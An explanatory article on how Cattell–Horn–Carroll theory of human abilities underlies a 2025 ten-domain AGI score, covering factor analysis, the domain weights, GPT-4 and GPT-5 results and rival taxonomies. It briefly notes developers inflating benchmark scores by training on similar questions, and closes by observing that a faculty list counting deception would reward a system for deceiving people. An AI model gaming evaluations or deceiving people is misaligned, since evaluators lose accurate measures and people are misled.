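# Human ability taxonomies such as Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory as weighting schemes for AGI definitions

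## Factor analysis and the Cattell–Horn–Carroll map of human abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do about as wide a range of mental work as a person can. Researchers disagree about how to tell when a system qualifies. One approach is to take a list of human mental abilities from psychology, test the system on each and add up the results. The best-known version, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), has ten domains worth 10% each. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored 27% on it, and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%.

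"A Definition of AGI" takes its ten domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a three-level map of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over roughly a century by giving people many different tests and studying how the scores correlated. Whether it is a suitable basis for defining AGI depends partly on what those psychologists measured and how they derived a list of abilities from the scores.

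### Why scores on different tests go together

People who score above average on a vocabulary test tend to score above average on number puzzles and memory tests too. There are many exceptions, but the tendency appears for nearly any pair of tests that require thinking. Psychologists measure it with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is 0 when scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other. When all the correlations in a set of mental tests are above zero, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. *Binet's Error* describes this as the central empirical finding of intelligence testing.

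The English psychologist Charles Spearman published an early table of this kind in *General Intelligence* (1904). At a preparatory school, he compared pupils' standing in Classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and with how finely they could tell two tones apart. All fifteen correlations were positive. Classics and French correlated at 0.83. The lowest correlation, 0.40, was between music and pitch discrimination, and music correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51). Spearman concluded that every branch of intellectual activity draws on one common function, in differing amounts. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated that this function correlated at 0.99 with Classics, 0.86 with mathematics and 0.70 with music. His samples were very small (a second school, in a village, supplied 24 children), so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern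 of positive correlations has held up much better.

A single underlying cause would produce the positive manifold, and Spearman suggested some sort of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that a number of narrower causes, each affecting some tests and not others, could do the same. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (2023) mentions several current theories that also explain it without one general ability. Process overlap theory holds that different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. According to mutualism, abilities help each other grow during childhood. For example, a good memory makes reading easier, and reading builds vocabulary. The theory of wired intelligence treats facts and skills as a network that gains connections as a person learns. All of these explanations predict positive correlations, so the positive manifold alone is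 not enough to show which is right.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many test scores using a few unobserved variables, called factors. The table below uses invented data. In number series, people continue a sequence. In mental rotation, they picture an object from another angle, and in digit span, they repeat a string of digits from memory.

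| | Vocabulary | General information | Number series | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 0.84 | | | |
| Number series | 0.72 | 0.64 | | |
| Mental rotation | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | |
| Digit span | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The simplest model has a single factor, which psychologists write as g:

x_i = λ_i g + e_i

Here x_i is a person's score on test i, scaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 1. The person's level on the general factor, g, is scaled the same way and is the same for every test they take. The factor loading, λ_i (lambda), is how strongly test i is related to the factor. It is usually between 0 and 1 and is the same for everyone. The rest of the score is e_i. In *The Vectors of Mind*, the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone (1934) divided this remainder into an ability that only the one test calls for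 and chance error.

If the remainders are unrelated to g and to each other, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

r_ij = λ_i λ_j

The analyst knows the correlations and works backwards to the loadings, leaving out general information for now. To find vocabulary's loading, the analyst multiplies its correlations with number series and mental rotation, then divides by the correlation between those two: 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The loadings of the other two tests cancel out, so 0.81 is vocabulary's loading squared, and the loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for number series, 0.7 for mental rotation and 0.6 for digit span. These four loadings reproduce all six correlations among the four tests. A squared loading is also the share of the variance in a test's scores that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for vocabulary and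 36% for digit span.

General information doesn't fit the pattern. Its correlations with the last three tests fit a loading of 0.8, so the model predicts a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with vocabulary, but the table has 0.84. The two tests have something in common beyond g, and an analyst would add a second factor on which only these two load. If they load on it equally, each loading is the square root of the 0.12 difference, or about 0.35. Psychologists call this a group factor because it runs through some of the tests but not all. The analyst names it by guessing what the two tests have in common, and might call it something like "verbal knowledge".

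Real scores are noisier than this, so no small set of loadings fits exactly and the software looks for the closest fit.

### From one general factor to CHC theory

Spearman had run into a group factor himself. Two Latin exercises and two French ones had less in common than his theory implied, and he attributed 26% of what each pair shared to something specific to the language. He regarded this as a quirk of very similar subjects, but Thurstone thought it was the normal case. Thurstone reanalysed twenty tests that the psychologist William Brown had used to support Spearman, and found that two factors were needed to explain them, with the verbal tests in one cluster and the perceptual tests in another. He later settled on seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and inductive reasoning.

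In 1934 Thurstone accepted that positive correlations among all intelligence tests made it legitimate to postulate a common factor of intelligence, although textbooks often describe him as rejecting g. He objected to the assumption that this was the only factor. He also pointed out an ambiguity that remains today. If each test is drawn as an arrow, with a smaller angle between two arrows for a higher correlation, the correlations fix the arrows relative to each other but not the axes used to measure them. An analyst can therefore rotate the axes, which changes the loadings but not the fit. Thurstone preferred to define abilities by clusters of arrows, because rotating the axes doesn't move them. But his clusters also correlated with each other, which left room for another factor above them.

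Raymond Cattell, who had studied under Spearman, divided general ability into fluid and crystallized intelligence in the early 1940s. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to solve new problems, and crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person gets from schooling and culture. Fluid ability peaks at around 20 and then declines, while crystallized ability keeps growing. In *Hebb and Cattell*, Brown (2016) reviewed the correspondence and concluded that Cattell had adopted and renamed the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B". Cattell's student John Horn extended the pair to nine or ten broad abilities by 1991, including visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

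John B. Carroll reanalysed more than 460 of other people's datasets and published the result in 1993 as *Human Cognitive Abilities*. His model has g at the top, eight broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* (2021) notes that Carroll's broad abilities were much the same as Horn's. This agreement supports the middle level of the map, though both men worked within the same tradition of testing.

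The merger was a practical matter. Kevin McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, traces it to a meeting in Dallas in March 1986 between Horn, Carroll and Richard Woodcock, an author of the Woodcock–Johnson test battery. In 1999 Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a joint name, because one publisher was preparing two batteries and the teams needed a common term for the underlying model. The three theorists never published a joint statement. McGrew, who worked with Horn and Carroll for close to two decades, likens the union to an arranged marriage. He reports that Horn and Carroll soon found the name misleading, and he now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

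Cattell, Horn and Carroll disagreed about the general factor, g. Horn rejected it as a statistical by-product that did not correspond to any ability or mechanism in the brain. Carroll accepted it and thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently people process information, although he conceded in later work that it could be a mathematical artifact. McGrew places Cattell between the two, as a proponent of several general capacities instead of one. *Overemphasized "g"* (2017) puts Cattell closer to Horn.

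The invented table shows why this was so hard to settle. An analyst can drop g and use two factors that correlate at 0.93. Vocabulary and general information load 0.97 and 0.86 on the first factor, and the other three tests load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the second. These two factors reproduce all ten correlations just as well as g plus a verbal factor did. Carroll would explain the 0.93 with a general factor, while Horn would leave it as a correlation between two abilities.

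Researchers can compare the rival models using larger test batteries, where the models no longer fit equally well. McGrew analysed 46 tests from 1,618 people aged 14 to 19, completing work he had begun with Carroll in 2003. Loadings on g ran from 0.25 to 0.86, and 35 of the 46 were at least 0.50. He concluded that Carroll's model did best, and explained that he had tried to interpret the results as Carroll would have. Yet *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, which McGrew co-wrote in the same year as this analysis, describes a later version of the battery as a network of broad abilities and finds no need for g.

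### The three levels and the broad abilities

CHC theory keeps Carroll's three levels: g at the top, for those who accept it, broad abilities in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom. Researchers have identified more than 80 narrow abilities, according to *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025). Each narrow ability corresponds closely to a particular kind of test. For example, fluid reasoning includes induction, which is working out a rule from examples, and long-term memory includes associative memory, which is recalling one half of an arbitrary pair on seeing the other. A single test can load on more than one level. In McGrew's analysis, a concept formation test loaded 0.54 on fluid reasoning in addition to its loading on g.

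McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces, runs as follows. The glosses are simplified.

| Broad ability | Code | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Gf | Solving new problems for which learned routines are not enough |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Gc | Knowledge, vocabulary and skills from schooling and culture; the newer name for crystallized intelligence |
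| Short-term memory | Gsm | Holding information in mind for a few seconds and using it; many now call it working memory (Gwm) |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | Glr | Storing information and recalling it fluently later |
| Visual processing | Gv | Perceiving, picturing and mentally manipulating shapes and scenes |
| Auditory processing | Ga | Telling sounds apart and working with them, speech included |
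| Processing speed | Gs | Getting through simple, familiar tasks quickly |
| Decision speed/reaction time | Gt | Responding quickly to a single signal or choice |
| Quantitative knowledge | Gq | Mathematics a person has learned |
| Reading and writing | Grw | Skill with written language, from spelling to composition |
| Domain-specific knowledge | Gkn | Expertise in a field that most people never study |
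| Psychomotor abilities | Gp | Controlled, coordinated bodily movement |
| Psychomotor speed | Gps | Speed of bodily movement |
| Tactile abilities | Gh | Recognising things by touch |
| Kinesthetic abilities | Gk | Sensing the position and movement of one's own body |
| Olfactory abilities | Go | Telling smells apart and remembering them |

The list is still changing. Researchers have since split long-term storage and retrieval into learning efficiency (Gl) and retrieval fluency (Gr), based on evidence that the two are separate broad abilities. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* counts 17 broad abilities in the version current in 2021, including three that were unconfirmed, one of them touch. Most work with the theory uses about eight.

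### From a map of differences to a list of requirements

Psychologists made this map to describe how people differ and to design test batteries. A test author can use it to check that a new battery covers each major broad ability without repeatedly measuring the same skill, such as vocabulary. School psychologists use it to identify a struggling pupil's weaknesses, and it has come up in US death-penalty cases that depend on whether the defendant has an intellectual disability. It is not a theory of how thinking works. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (2026) uses CHC theory to sort cognitive and mathematics tests, and states that the theory does not explain why mathematical skills develop.

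Factor analysis also detects only abilities on which people differ. If everyone could repeat exactly seven digits, digit span would correlate with nothing and would not appear on the map, however much human thinking depended on it. *Binet's Error* makes the related argument that the whole field focused on how many abilities there are and neglected what makes a mental task difficult.

Hendrycks and colleagues, with McGrew among the co-authors, adapt CHC's broad abilities into ten domains and present them as necessary for AGI, so a system that lacks one cannot reach 100%. One advantage of the CHC list is that psychologists drew it up before there were language models to evaluate, so they could not have chosen its categories to favour one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits CHC theory with this independent origin, but distinguishes it from later decisions about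 how to adapt the tests for AI, weight them and certify a result. Treating the ways people differ as requirements for a general mind is also a later decision, and it needs a separate argument because correlations between people's test scores cannot justify it.

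## How the ten-domain AGI score of 2025 is built

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility means the breadth of a person's abilities, and proficiency means their depth. To turn this definition into a number, they divide mental ability into ten domains, divide each domain into narrower tasks and assign points to every task. A system's AGI Score is the total it earns out of 100 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

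The score covers only mental abilities. It leaves out motor skills and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues don't want to measure the quality of a machine's sensors and moving parts. It also leaves out economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper has a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost every job better and more cheaply than people, including physical jobs. A high AGI Score therefore does not directly predict how much work AI will take over.

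### The ten domains

The table shows the domains, the corresponding CHC broad abilities, and the points GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned. Each domain is worth 10 points, so a domain score of 70% adds 7 points to the total.

| Domain | CHC broad abilities | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge; domain-specific knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
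| Mathematics | Quantitative knowledge | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Short-term (working) memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning efficiency | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Processing speed; decision speed/reaction time; some psychomotor speed | 3 | 3 |
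| **AGI Score** | | **27** | **57** |

If D_i is a system's domain score on domain i, the formula is:

AGI Score = 0.1 × D_1 + 0.1 × D_2 + … + 0.1 × D_10

GPT-5's ten domain scores sum to 57 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, one point higher, which is the smallest step on the scale.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 17 of those points came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. Another 12 came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do at all when it was scored. The last point came from general knowledge. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

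The domains don't match the CHC abilities one to one. General knowledge combines two of the sixteen broad abilities on McGrew's list. Speed combines three, though psychomotor speed is tested mainly by a task of moving a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues also adopt the newer split of long-term storage and retrieval into two abilities, so long-term memory carries 20 points while fluid reasoning carries 10. Psychomotor, tactile, kinesthetic and olfactory abilities have no domain.

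### The tasks inside each domain

The ten domains break down into 47 parts. The next table gives GPT-5's points on each part out of the points available.

| Domain | Parts and GPT-5's points |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2/2, science 2/2, social science 2/2, history 2/2, culture 1/2 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1/1, reading comprehension 3/3, writing 3/3, English usage 3/3 |
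| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2/2, algebra 2/2, geometry 2/2, probability 2/2, calculus 2/2 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2/2, induction 2/4, theory of mind 2/2, planning 1/1, adaptation 0/1 |
| Working memory | Text 2/2, sound 0/2, images and video 1/4, combinations of these 1/2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 0/4, meaning 0/3, exact wording or layout 0/3 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 4/6, avoiding hallucinations 0/4 |
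| Visual processing | Perception 2/4, generating images and video 2/3, visual reasoning 0/2, spatial scanning 0/1 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4/4, synthetic voice 2/3, hearing speech sounds 0/1, rhythm 0/1, musical judgment 0/1 |
| Speed | Reading 1/1, writing 1/1, arithmetic 1/1, searching 0/1, comparing items side by side 0/1, simple reaction 0/1, choice reaction 0/1, inspection 0/1, mental comparison 0/1, mouse pointer 0/1 |

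Most of these parts correspond to a narrow ability in CHC theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues usually name. Deduction, for example, is what psychologists call general sequential reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues name no such ability for theory of mind (working out what other people know or want), planning, adaptation, avoiding hallucinations or having a natural synthetic voice. Together these parts are worth 11 points. Psychologists testing people have little reason to check whether a voice sounds robotic, so at least some of these parts come from experience with AI systems rather than from factor analysis.

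The domains are weighted equally, but the parts within them are worth from 1 to 6 points. Speech recognition gets 4 points (2 for clean recordings and 2 for noisy ones), twice as many as deduction. Moving a mouse pointer quickly gets 1 point, the same as planning. Fluency gets the most, at 6 points, but it consists of six small tasks, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute.

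Hendrycks and colleagues explain a few of these inner weights. Visual working memory gets 4 points while text and sound get 2 each, because the reading and auditory domains already test some memory for text and sound. Induction gets 4 because it is tested once in words and once in pictures. They give no comparable reason for the 4 points on speech recognition. If every part counted equally within its domain, GPT-5's total would drop from 57% to about 53%, mostly because of auditory processing, where GPT-5 has full marks on speech recognition and nothing on three of the other four parts.

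The domains also overlap. A system that can't see loses at least 16 points: all 10 for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory and 2 for the picture version of the induction test. It also loses points on tasks such as remembering a film or naming objects in a slideshow. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this overlap because most real tasks need several abilities at once. Following a film, for instance, takes vision, hearing and working memory.

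### How a grader awards points

The most common scoring rule is a cut-off. To earn the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, a system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the web. A model that makes up answers to 6% of them gets zero, the same as one that makes up 60%. The rule for visual reasoning is stricter, because a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clock faces, to earn the 2 points.

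Other rules give partial credit. In mathematics, a system gets 1 point in each branch for rudimentary skill and 2 for proficiency. In algebra, rudimentary skill means solving problems at the level of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and proficiency means solving problems from school competitions. Perception has five tasks, including recognising objects in distorted images and spotting physically impossible events in a video. Proficiency at one task earns 2 points and proficiency at all five earns 4, so a system proficient at four tasks gets the same 2 points as a system proficient at one.

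The points for science, social science and history are capped. A system can earn its science points by scoring 5, the top mark, on Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry or biology, which American high-school students take for college credit. One subject earns 1 point and two earn the full 2, so a system that knows no biology can still get full marks for science. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test for "appreciable knowledge of science", which doesn't require every subject.

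The human standard varies between tasks. For speed, the grader compares the system with the average well-educated adult, and any time the system spends "thinking" before it answers counts against it. Several of the speed tasks involve images or sound, and GPT-5 processed both slowly. Like GPT-4, it earned speed points only for reading, writing and simple arithmetic.

Unlike ordinary AI benchmarks, the tests of long-term memory storage span more than one session. The grader shows the system something new, such as a phone number, a 3,000-word story or a cartoon alien with a name. The system then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and the grader asks about the material in a new session. For a user's preferences, such as always using the Oxford comma, the gap is a week's worth of experiences. The new session is needed because a language model can refer back to anything earlier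 in the same conversation, which counts here as working memory, however long the conversation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on these tests.

### On-the-spot reasoning, step by step

GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning come from five parts.

Deduction is worth 2 points. Each question gives a few statements, for example about who knows whom, and the model has to work out what must follow from them. A score of 86% on the LogiQA 2.0 benchmark, about the human level, is enough for both points, which GPT-5 received.

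Induction is worth 4 points and is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person sees a grid of shapes with one missing and chooses the shape that completes the pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets, which a model is less likely to have been trained on, and average the results to estimate the system's percentile among people. The system gets no points below the 50th percentile, 1 point from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points from the 90th upward. The grader scores a version described in words and a version in pictures separately this way, then adds the points. GPT-5 got 2 points in total, which could mean 2 on one version and none on the other, or 1 on each.

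Theory of mind is worth 2 points. In one example, a shopper takes a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside to the checkout, and the question is whether she is likely to know about the mould. To earn the points, a system must match human-level scores of 87.5% on one benchmark and 85.4% on another. GPT-5 got both points.

Planning is worth 1 point, which a system earns by scoring at least 90% on each of two benchmarks. A typical problem is to arrange a 14-day trip through three cities when direct flights connect only some of them and the traveller has to meet a friend in one city on certain days. GPT-5 earned the point.

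Adaptation is also worth 1 point. It uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards without being told whether to go by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. Making fewer than 15 errors earns the point, which GPT-5 didn't get.

The scores on the five parts add up to 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. GPT-4 got 0 on all five, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as "negligible" reasoning ability. GPT-4 missed every cut-off but may still have answered some questions correctly, so a scale with finer steps could have shown a smaller jump between the two models.

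### Why every domain gets 10%

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for weighting each domain equally, at 10%. The first is "to prioritize breadth", so that a system can't come close to a full AGI score by doing well in only a few domains. The second is that they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, scores on fluid reasoning tests strongly predict scores on other mental tests, which might justify giving reasoning extra weight, but the same correlation may not hold for AI systems.

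The first reason fits the definition, which is about versatility. The second is weaker, because uncertainty about which abilities matter in a machine applies just as much within the domains, where the weights are unequal. It also takes the list of ten domains as given. Someone equally unsure about every ability who started from a different list would arrive at different weights. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible configurations, accept that other schemes "could be reasonable" and suggest that future work try them.

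They also warn that the total alone could be misleading. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and so would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the AGI Score.

### A list of tasks rather than a test

Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks for the AGI Score, illustrate them with examples, and leave the grader to choose the best tests available at the time, so there is no single program that a developer can run on a new model. Where they name a benchmark, they usually treat a good result as necessary for the points but not sufficient. For example, a grader can withhold the 2 points for theory of mind from a system that passes both of the named benchmarks. For some tasks, such as deduction, a benchmark result is enough, provided the grader has checked that the system didn't memorise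 the answers and can still cope when the questions change slightly.

The main argument for this arrangement is that fixed datasets go out of date. Developers sometimes train on questions very similar to those in a well-known benchmark, which raises the score without improving the underlying skill. A benchmark also rarely covers all of the ability it is named after. A grader who works from a task description can reword the questions or write new ones.

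Two graders can reach different totals for the same model, partly because some tasks have no numerical cut-off. For example, a synthetic voice has to sound natural, and graders have only a written list of examples to help them decide what counts as a complicated image. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such differences and suggest that different people publish their own estimates, so that readers can decide whether they find a grader's judgment reasonable. They report no study of how far independent graders agree, so nobody knows how large a gap between two models' scores has to be to show a real difference.

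The model's settings can also affect its score. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which the software chooses between answering quickly and thinking for longer. Always using the longer mode might raise the same model's reasoning score and lower its speed score. Hendrycks and colleagues also list as a limitation that the examples lean towards the United States and the English language.

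### Models since GPT-5

Nobody seems to have published a full AGI Score for a model released in 2026. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. Todd still cites GPT-5's 57% in *Do we already have AGI?*, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* relies on evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI. By the end of 2026, the 57% describes a model more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

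There is good evidence that reasoning has improved. The three reasoning points GPT-5 missed were for induction and adaptation, and Hendrycks and colleagues relate both tasks to ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on the first two versions. Leading models at first scored around 1% on the third version, which consists of unfamiliar games. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, OpenAI's Astra model has since scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which improved the model's memory. A model that can work out the rules of a new game as it plays would probably earn the adaptation point, although neither result is a score on Raven's matrices or the card-sorting test.

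Full marks for reasoning would only raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 60%. The other 40 missing points are in memory storage (10), speed (7), working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing (6 each), auditory processing (4) and general knowledge (1). Forrester credits Astra with learning for itself within one session, but this earns no points for memory storage because the storage tests require a new session. A developer could have the model save notes and read them later, but graders might disagree about whether that counts as the system's own memory.

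Avoiding hallucinations is worth 4 points. A model that recalls more facts than its predecessor won't necessarily earn those points, because it can still make up an answer when it lacks the correct one. VentureBeat describes a newer test, AA-Omniscience, that measures factual recall and hallucination separately across 6,000 questions, and points out that the most accurate models aren't always the most trustworthy.

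In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. They listed abstract reasoning, an intuitive grasp of physics, memory for places, hallucinations and continual learning as obstacles. The year has passed and nobody has published such a score, but without a new grading of recent models, this only weakly confirms their prediction. Abstract reasoning now looks like a much smaller obstacle.

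Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, argued with Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an essay published the same month, that the remaining progress toward AGI would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja put the chance of a score of at least 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note to the essay, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in that forecast.

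## Choosing among taxonomies of ability

Hendrycks and colleagues could have started from a different list of abilities. Psychologists have proposed several alternatives to CHC theory, and AI researchers have begun to draw up their own. If every category counts equally, choosing a list also means choosing the weights, because a category is worth a tenth of the total on a list of ten but a third on a list of three.

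### The case for CHC theory

CHC theory has more factor-analytic evidence than any of its rivals. Much of this evidence comes from Carroll's *Human cognitive abilities*, which covers more than seventy years of research on language, thinking, memory, perception, creativity and mental speed. A taxonomy based on less research would be more likely to omit an ability that psychologists already know how to test.

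The theory also comes with ready-made tasks. McGill and Dombrowski (2019) describe the theory as a blueprint for developing modern intelligence tests and a guide to interpreting the scores. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI system has associative memory can therefore adapt an existing task and draw on what psychologists know about how people do on it. The list of abilities is also older than language models, so it wasn't tailored to them.

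Popularity with test publishers is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a factor analysis of a battery designed to measure eight CHC abilities has a good chance of finding those eight. Much of the research supporting the theory used such batteries, and critics complain that the theory is closely tied to one product, the Woodcock–Johnson. Even so, the expected factors don't always appear. McGill and Dombrowski point to a growing body of independent research that casts doubt on how well many tests match the CHC model.

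### What the broad abilities add to g

A person's score on a broad ability partly reflects g, so psychologists ask how much of the score would be left without it. The invented data used earlier to explain factor analysis can show how they work this out. Vocabulary and general information loaded 0.9 and 0.8 on g, and about 0.35 each on a verbal factor. Suppose a psychologist adds the two tests together to get a verbal score:

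- The variance of the verbal score is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.84 = 3.68.
- The part due to g is (0.9 + 0.8)² = 2.89, or 79%.
- The part due to the verbal factor is (2 × 0.346)² = 0.48, or 13%.
- The other 8% is due to chance error and to whatever only one of the tests measures.

Psychologists call the 13% figure omega hierarchical subscale (ωHS). When ωHS is this low, a high verbal score mostly reflects high g and is weak evidence that the person is especially good with words.

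Benson, Beaujean and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies*, calculated figures like these for a selection of Carroll's own datasets. Carroll had used exploratory factor analysis, which finds the grouping of tests that best explains their correlations. Benson and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies a grouping beforehand and checks how well it fits. They concluded that Carroll had probably extracted too many broad abilities from most of the datasets, and that almost none of these abilities added much to g. Processing speed and visual processing were exceptions. In a correction to the paper, they reported relatively high ωHS values for both, which exceeded the corresponding values for g.

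Carroll also had to assemble his list from many datasets, because hardly any of them covered the whole range of abilities. All but two of the 461 contained three or fewer broad factors. In a dataset from ninth-grade boys in a large American survey, Carroll found seven narrow abilities. His theory sorts these under four broad ones, but the data supported only a single broad factor.

Critics also argue that the theory explains little and makes no testable predictions, and that nobody has shown that it helps schools identify or teach children with specific learning disorders.

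The statistical objections matter more to a school psychologist than to someone defining AGI. A low ωHS means that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so separate scores add little to an overall one. It doesn't mean that a mind could do without the ability. But the objections weaken the case for giving each domain exactly 10%, because psychometrics can't justify ten equal shares if the data support three or four broad abilities about as well as ten.

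### Rival accounts of human ability

In 2005 the psychologists Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard proposed a model with only three broad factors below g: verbal, perceptual and image rotation (VPR). It extends Philip Vernon's older model, which separated verbal and educational abilities from spatial and mechanical ones.

CHC theory separates the ability to solve new problems from acquired knowledge, whereas Johnson and Bouchard's model groups tests by subject matter. For example, a quiz about engines goes with spatial puzzles in their model but with other tests of knowledge in CHC theory.

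Major, Johnson and Deary (2012), in *Comparing Models of Intelligence in Project TALENT*, tested the VPR model against CHC theory and Horn's extended version of fluid and crystallized intelligence. Project TALENT was an American survey that gave 60 tests to about 376,000 high-school students in 1960. Major and colleagues divided the students into eight samples by sex and grade and compared the models twice, once using 37 tests and once using only 22, without the tests of specific knowledge. The VPR model fitted best in every sample both times.

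This is fairly strong evidence, because nobody had designed the Project TALENT tests around any of the three theories. But Johnson was comparing her own model with its rivals. The battery also had no listening tests, so the result can't show whether hearing should be a separate category.

Grouping tests by subject matter, such as verbal or perceptual, has an advantage for AI because it doesn't require guessing what the test-taker has seen. Tests of fluid reasoning do require this guess, because the puzzles must be new to the test-taker. A psychologist can make a reasonable guess about what is new to schoolchildren. But a language model has trained on a large share of the public internet, so a puzzle that is new to most people may be familiar to the model, and its "fluid" score may partly measure memory.

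The VPR model would make a strange AGI score, however. With equal weights, a third of the total would depend on rotating objects in the mind, which isn't a separate domain in the AGI Score. Long-term memory and hearing would have no category.

Howard Gardner's 1983 theory of multiple intelligences would change the weights in another direction. Gardner looked for abilities that brain damage can destroy while sparing others, that appear in prodigies, or that have their own evolutionary history, rather than using factor analysis. His list now has eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (recognising plants, animals and other things in nature). If each counted for 12.5%, music would have about six times the 2 points it gets in the AGI Score, and bodily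 movement would go from zero to 12.5%.

The theory is popular with teachers, but psychologists have found less support for it. Several of the intelligences have no well-established test, and scores on tests of the more academic ones correlate with each other, as scores on other mental tests do.

Carroll thought g, the general factor, was probably a real cause of people's scores. In process overlap theory and mutualism, g is a result, a bit like a price index, which summarises prices without causing them. In process overlap theory, the processes that different tests share are especially those that control attention and hold information in mind. An AGI score based on this theory would therefore list processes instead of subject areas, and would probably give a lot of weight to attention and working memory. Mutualism could suggest which abilities speed up the growth of others, but it doesn't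 provide a list of abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't need to settle this argument, because their total is an index that they can calculate whether or not a single cause lies behind the scores. The argument matters more to anyone who wants to give extra weight to tests that load highly on g, which would be odd if g is only a summary.

### Lists made for AI

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind list ten "cognitive faculties" in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They drew the list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Unlike a list from factor analysis, it can therefore include abilities in which people hardly differ.

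Eight of the faculties are basic building blocks:

- **Perception:** taking in and interpreting images, sound and text.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech and actions, such as controlling a computer.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions, while still noticing the unexpected.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills, for example by practice or by watching someone else.
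- **Memory:** keeping facts, events and skills over time, and discarding what is out of date.
- **Reasoning:** drawing conclusions by deduction, induction, analogy and similar methods.
- **Metacognition:** knowing one's own abilities and limits, noticing mistakes and judging how likely an answer is to be right.
- **Executive functions:** setting goals, planning, suppressing habits, switching between tasks and using working memory.

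The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the first eight. Social cognition covers reading people's expressions, working out what they think, and social skills, including persuasion and deception, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge could be harmful. A system's score based on this list would rise if it became better at deceiving people.

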